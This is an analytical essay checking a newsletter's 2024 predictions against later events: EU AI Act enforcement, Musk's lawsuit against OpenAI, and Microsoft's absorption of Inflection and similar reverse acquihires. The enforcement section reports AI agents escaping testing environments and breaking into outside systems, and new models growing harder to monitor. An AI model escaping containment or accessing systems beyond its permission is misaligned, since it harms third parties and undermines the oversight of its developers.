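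Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained about the pay for technical staff who would develop tests for the largest models. They would get €3,877 to €4,387 a month, while most technology companies paid interns more than $8,000. Clark didn't expect a regulator to match industry pay, only to be "in the ballpark". The figures may have been after tax, which would narrow the gap, but Mowshowitz still thought governments would have to do better to keep talented people. He was right, because an office that can't test a model itself has to rely on what the developer reports.

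### The law in December 2026

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July 2026 and says it also eased some duties and added new bans. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the rules were delayed because the technical standards and official guidelines weren't ready.

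The rules for large models stayed on schedule. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how, so in July 2025 the EU published a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*, the code is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies only to the few companies above the systemic-risk threshold. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

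Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Meta's head of global affairs saying that the code went far beyond the Act. OpenAI said it would sign. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that the French developer Mistral and other European companies had asked for a two-year delay to the whole Act, and that the Commission declined.

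Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026) describes its powers. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce risks. In extreme cases it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for giving a misleading answer. Before ordering measures, the Commission normally negotiates with the developer and can make the developer's promises binding.

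### The first enforcement

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 developers received them, and those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. According to Cornelißen, these requests went mainly to companies that weren't already talking to the Office.

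The harder cases came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed over the summer that AI agents had got out of their testing environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had gained access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

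Mowshowitz's doubt about human control looks justified so far. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks had applied for almost a year when OpenAI disclosed the first of these break-ins. It hadn't prevented them, although the Commission couldn't yet punish anyone. The Act's exemption for research is a more serious weakness, and some of the lawyers Constantin cites think it covers testing. If they are right, the law doesn't apply to the stage at which both companies lost control of their agents.

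His low opinion of European officials' understanding now looks less justified. The Commission is asking whether developers can contain and monitor their models, as someone worried about loss of control would, whatever Tudorache meant by "existential". Europe has had mixed success in exporting its regulatory model. American companies have to answer the Commission if they want to sell in Europe, but Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that Brussels has so far failed to persuade Donald Trump to back a global agreement on AI.

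Clark's worry about expertise also remains. Uuk summarises an open letter, backed by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, which warns that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption.

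## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft's hiring from Inflection

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, asking the court to decide what the company's purpose was. Less than three weeks later, Microsoft hired almost everyone at the start-up Inflection without buying the company. Mowshowitz treated the lawsuit as a joke and the hiring as a disguised takeover.

### What Musk alleged

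Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others. He alleged that they had made a "Founding Agreement" with him, under which OpenAI would develop AGI for humanity's benefit rather than for profit, and would share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. Nobody had signed a document with that title. Musk based his claim on emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, and argued that he had relied on the agreement when he gave OpenAI money.

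He also attacked OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, whose licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's board decided when a system counted as AGI. Musk claimed that GPT-4 already did, citing a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers had called it an early, incomplete version of AGI. If so, Microsoft's licence did not cover GPT-4. He also claimed that the board formed after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 knew too little about AI, and was too close to Altman and Microsoft, to decide independently whether a system was AGI.

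Musk asked the court to make OpenAI open its research to the public and stop using it to enrich Microsoft or OpenAI's own executives. He also wanted a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered on 5 March with a statement and a set of old emails, which Mowshowitz reprinted in AI #54. OpenAI said Musk had donated less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. In 2015 Musk had urged the founders to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.

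By 2017 the founders had worked out that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than a charity could raise. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company, but he wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board, and the job of chief executive. He withheld funding during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, helped pay salaries. Musk then suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla. In February 2018 he forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI use Tesla as its "cash cow", and called the idea "exactly right". He left OpenAI later that month.

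The most awkward email for Musk came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who told him that it would make sense to become less open as AGI came closer. Sutskever explained that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the best recruitment strategy in the short term. OpenAI left out that remark when it quoted him in its statement, but it printed the full email underneath.

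OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so they are not a neutral record. But they make it hard to believe that Musk thought the founders were promising permanent openness, or that he objected in principle to a for-profit company.

### Why Mowshowitz thought the suit was silly

Mowshowitz considered setting up a prediction market on the case but found it "so profoundly silly" that he didn't bother. For the legal reasons, he sent readers to a thread by the lawyer Cecilia Ziniti, who argued that OpenAI had breached no contract and that GPT-4 was not AGI. He added almost nothing to either point. He took the first on trust as a lawyer's judgment, and the second needed little argument, since GPT-4 could not do anything like the full range of a person's intellectual work.

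Mowshowitz also criticized OpenAI's explanation of its name. As an opponent of open weights, he was glad that OpenAI kept its work closed, but he thought Sutskever's definition was "a pretty rich use of the word 'open'". Musk offered to drop the case if OpenAI renamed itself ClosedAI, and Mowshowitz presented the offer as a measure of how seriously Musk took the lawsuit. He also noticed that OpenAI had blacked out names in the emails with bars whose lengths gave clues to the names, and that Claude had worked out one of them. He thought a company that expects to protect superintelligent AI from spies should be better at redacting emails.

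Musk's complaint about the board deserved more attention, and Mowshowitz made a similar one five days later. OpenAI had just appointed three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board with them. In *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, Mowshowitz argued that a board's purpose is to control the company, which means deciding whether to fire the chief executive and who will sit on the board next. As far as he could tell, none of the three new directors understood the technology or had ever said anything about existential risk. He doubted that anyone on the board, except possibly Adam D'Angelo, could check Altman's technical claims.

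Mowshowitz didn't think Altman controlled the board, since the new members had no known strong ties to him and Microsoft had not obtained a seat. He expected them to let Altman do as he liked unless there was another crisis. He wanted the board to add at least one more technical expert and one strong advocate for taking extinction seriously. OpenAI partly met the first request in August 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who works on AI safety, joined the board. In 2025 Simo, one of the new members, took a job under Altman running OpenAI's applications business.

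### From a contract to a charity

Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so no judge ruled on that complaint. He sued again that August, this time in federal court. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's plans to restructure while the case continued, but offered an early trial. In January 2026 she decided there was enough evidence to put the case before a jury. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April, according to Scripps News.

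By then Musk had changed his main claims to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Breach of charitable trust means, roughly, that people accepted money for a charitable purpose and didn't use it for that purpose. Unjust enrichment means that someone has kept a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. Neither claim depends on a commercial contract, and a jury can decide both without settling whether GPT-4 is AGI. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that the donation at issue was $38 million, which fits OpenAI's figure from 2024.

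Musk had also raised his demands. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* lists hundreds of billions of dollars in damages from OpenAI, Microsoft and the other defendants, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had been unconditional and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). They also called the suit an attempt to slow a competitor to xAI, the AI company Musk had founded in 2023. Musk denied this, but the timing of his filings didn't help him, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

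On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury had three claims before it (Field, *Elon Musk loses his case against Sam Altman*, 2026). Two were filed too late, and the third also failed.

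The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. For his federal suit to be on time, Musk could not have known of the alleged wrongs before August 2021 for the first claim, or August 2022 for the second. The jury found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The emails that OpenAI published in the first week of the dispute also concerned what Musk knew and when.

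Musk complained that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, because the verdict form covered only timing. But appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Fortune (2026) reported that the judge said there was so much evidence for this one that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The Ninth Circuit does not seem to have ruled on an appeal as of early December 2026.

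Mowshowitz was fair to call the complaint he was writing about "profoundly silly". Musk dropped it before a judge could test it, and its most eye-catching claim, that GPT-4 was AGI, played no part in the later verdict. But the description doesn't fit the whole dispute. Whether the founders of a charity may turn it into one of the most valuable companies in the world is a serious question, and a federal judge thought Musk had enough evidence to take his version of it to trial. Mowshowitz missed that question in AI #54, perhaps because Musk had obscured it with weaker ones.

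### A chatbot few people used

Inflection was a much smaller company, with about 70 employees. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, started it with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, who had helped OpenAI through its cash shortage. Its product was Pi, a chatbot designed to be a friendly and emotionally perceptive companion. In early March 2024 the company released Inflection-2.5, a new model for Pi, and said that it "approaches GPT-4's performance" after training with only 40% as much compute as GPT-4.

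In AI #55, Mowshowitz pointed out that "approaches" can mean many things when a company chooses the benchmarks, and that the model was still behind GPT-4 on the ones Inflection highlighted. Three of the five tests on Inflection's chart didn't have proper names. Inflection had run the tests without some of the features of the public version of Pi, and warned that users might notice small differences. Mowshowitz replied that such changes usually make a model worse.

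Mowshowitz was more bothered by Inflection's report that the average conversation lasted 33 minutes and that one in ten ran for more than an hour. He found this creepy, though he suspected the average included a lot of idle time. Inflection also claimed "extraordinary safety standards". Mowshowitz had no idea what these were, and considered the company's published safety commitments clearly worse than those of the larger laboratories. He conceded that Pi itself had probably never been very dangerous.

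Mowshowitz's contents list for that issue described Inflection's models as seemingly invisible. In its *Summary of phase 1 decision*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority later similarly found that Pi, Inflection's chatbot, had a very small share of British visits to chatbots and, unlike many competitors, had not managed to increase or keep its users. But the regulator judged Pi broadly comparable to many rivals in general intelligence and accuracy.

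### The deal of 19 March

Five days after AI #55, Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, and that most of his staff were coming with him. Inflection would continue under new management and sell to businesses.

In AI #56, Mowshowitz quoted venture capitalist Tony Wang, who called Microsoft's hiring from Inflection "basically an acquisition" that didn't need regulatory approval. Mowshowitz thought it also spared Microsoft from paying for the company. Microsoft only had to pay "Suleyman and Hoffman" and the other employees' new salaries, while the investors who had recently put in $1.3 billion, including Nvidia and Microsoft itself, had lost most of their money. Microsoft's share price barely moved, which seemed reasonable to him.

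He also saw a resemblance to what Microsoft had said it would do to OpenAI. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to go. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it gave way within days because it would have been left in charge of an almost empty company. Microsoft carried out the plan with Inflection, whose leaders did not resist.

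Mowshowitz was wrong about the money. Microsoft did pay, and reports of the payment were circulating by the next day. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, breaks the payment down into $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Guo (2024) wrote in a newsletter of 22 March that the investors were reportedly "being made whole".

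That is hard to reconcile with the totals, since $650 million is only half of the $1.3 billion raised in the last round, as *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* also points out. The licence fee alone couldn't have repaid everyone. Inflection may have had unspent cash, and some investors may have settled for less. Solis (2024), a business commentator, put the investors' "positive" return in quotation marks because he thought it was only technically positive. Even in the worst case, investors got about half the money back, though that was probably a poor result for people who had valued the company at $4 billion a year earlier.

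He also seems to have been wrong about Reid Hoffman, who did not join Microsoft's staff. Hoffman was already on Microsoft's board, and The Verge reported that he was the only Inflection founder to stay on the start-up's board. A researcher with the same surname, Jordan Hoffman, did move to Microsoft and later led its AI hub in London, according to Jackson's (2024) *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI’s Partnership a Merger*.

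### Was it an acquisition?

Others shared Mowshowitz's view. The technology newsletter Stratechery called the deal an acquisition "in everything but name". Fortune (2024) said it was impossible to imagine Microsoft buying Inflection outright without a challenge from regulators. They had opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI that January.

In the United States, companies must notify the government of large purchases of shares or assets and wait before completing them. Hiring people is not such a purchase, and a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the seller free to license the same technology to others, generally doesn't count as one. Microsoft hired the staff and took a non-exclusive licence, and the two companies filed no notice. Fridman (2026), in a law review comment, argues that the effect on competition was nearly identical to that of an ordinary takeover, because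 Microsoft took over Inflection's old mission while the remaining company changed direction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for mergers with the Justice Department, began looking at the deal in 2024, but no public case seems to have resulted.

British law is more flexible. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the authority asked for comments in April, opened a formal inquiry in July and announced its decision on 4 September. It first had to decide whether Microsoft had taken over an "enterprise", meaning at least part of a business's activities. It found that Microsoft had, because the team, with its know-how and the licensed technology, could continue the same product plans there. It added that acquiring a team without any other assets might also be enough.

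The CMA then cleared the deal. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business, which put Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of British chatbot visits above 25%, but Inflection contributed at most five percentage points. Rival companies did not see Pi as a serious threat and could easily copy its features if customers began to want them.

The British regulator agreed with Mowshowitz that the hiring was in substance a takeover, and more or less agreed with him that Inflection didn't matter much. The clearance also complicates the idea that hiring the staff let Microsoft escape the law. If Microsoft had bought Inflection, British regulators would presumably have approved it, though American regulators might not have. Microsoft certainly gained speed, because it had the staff at work for nearly six months before anyone ruled on whether it could keep them.

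### The deals that followed

Other companies soon used the same structure, now known as a "reverse acquihire". In June 2024 Amazon hired the founders of Adept, a start-up building AI agents, along with about two-thirds of its employees, and licensed its technology. In the largest case, in December 2025, Nvidia licensed the designs of Groq, which makes chips for running AI models, and hired its chief executive, Jonathan Ross. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, quotes Forbes describing the deal as "a merger without the paperwork". Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, puts the price at $17 billion, while earlier reports said $20 billion.

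American regulators have become more suspicious since then. In January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies use such deals to get around merger review, according to LexisNexis. He did not offer a clear test and said no single rule fits every case, Mondaq reports. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged the FTC and the Justice Department to stop large technology companies from avoiding the usual reviews. *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by March the FTC's top antitrust official was saying these deals appear designed solely to avoid the reporting rules.

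The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to escape review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). *规避反垄断审查？* by 许, a Chinese summary of the *New York Times*'s reporting, says that the inquiry began soon after the deal and that investigators might find nothing wrong. If they find a violation, the likely penalty is a fine, and nobody expects the department to undo the deal.

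A fine may not deter companies if they can keep the people and the technology. In August 2026, while that investigation was under way, Nvidia was reportedly planning to pay $6 billion to license models from Poolside, another AI start-up, invest a further $1 billion in it and hire more than a hundred of its employees.
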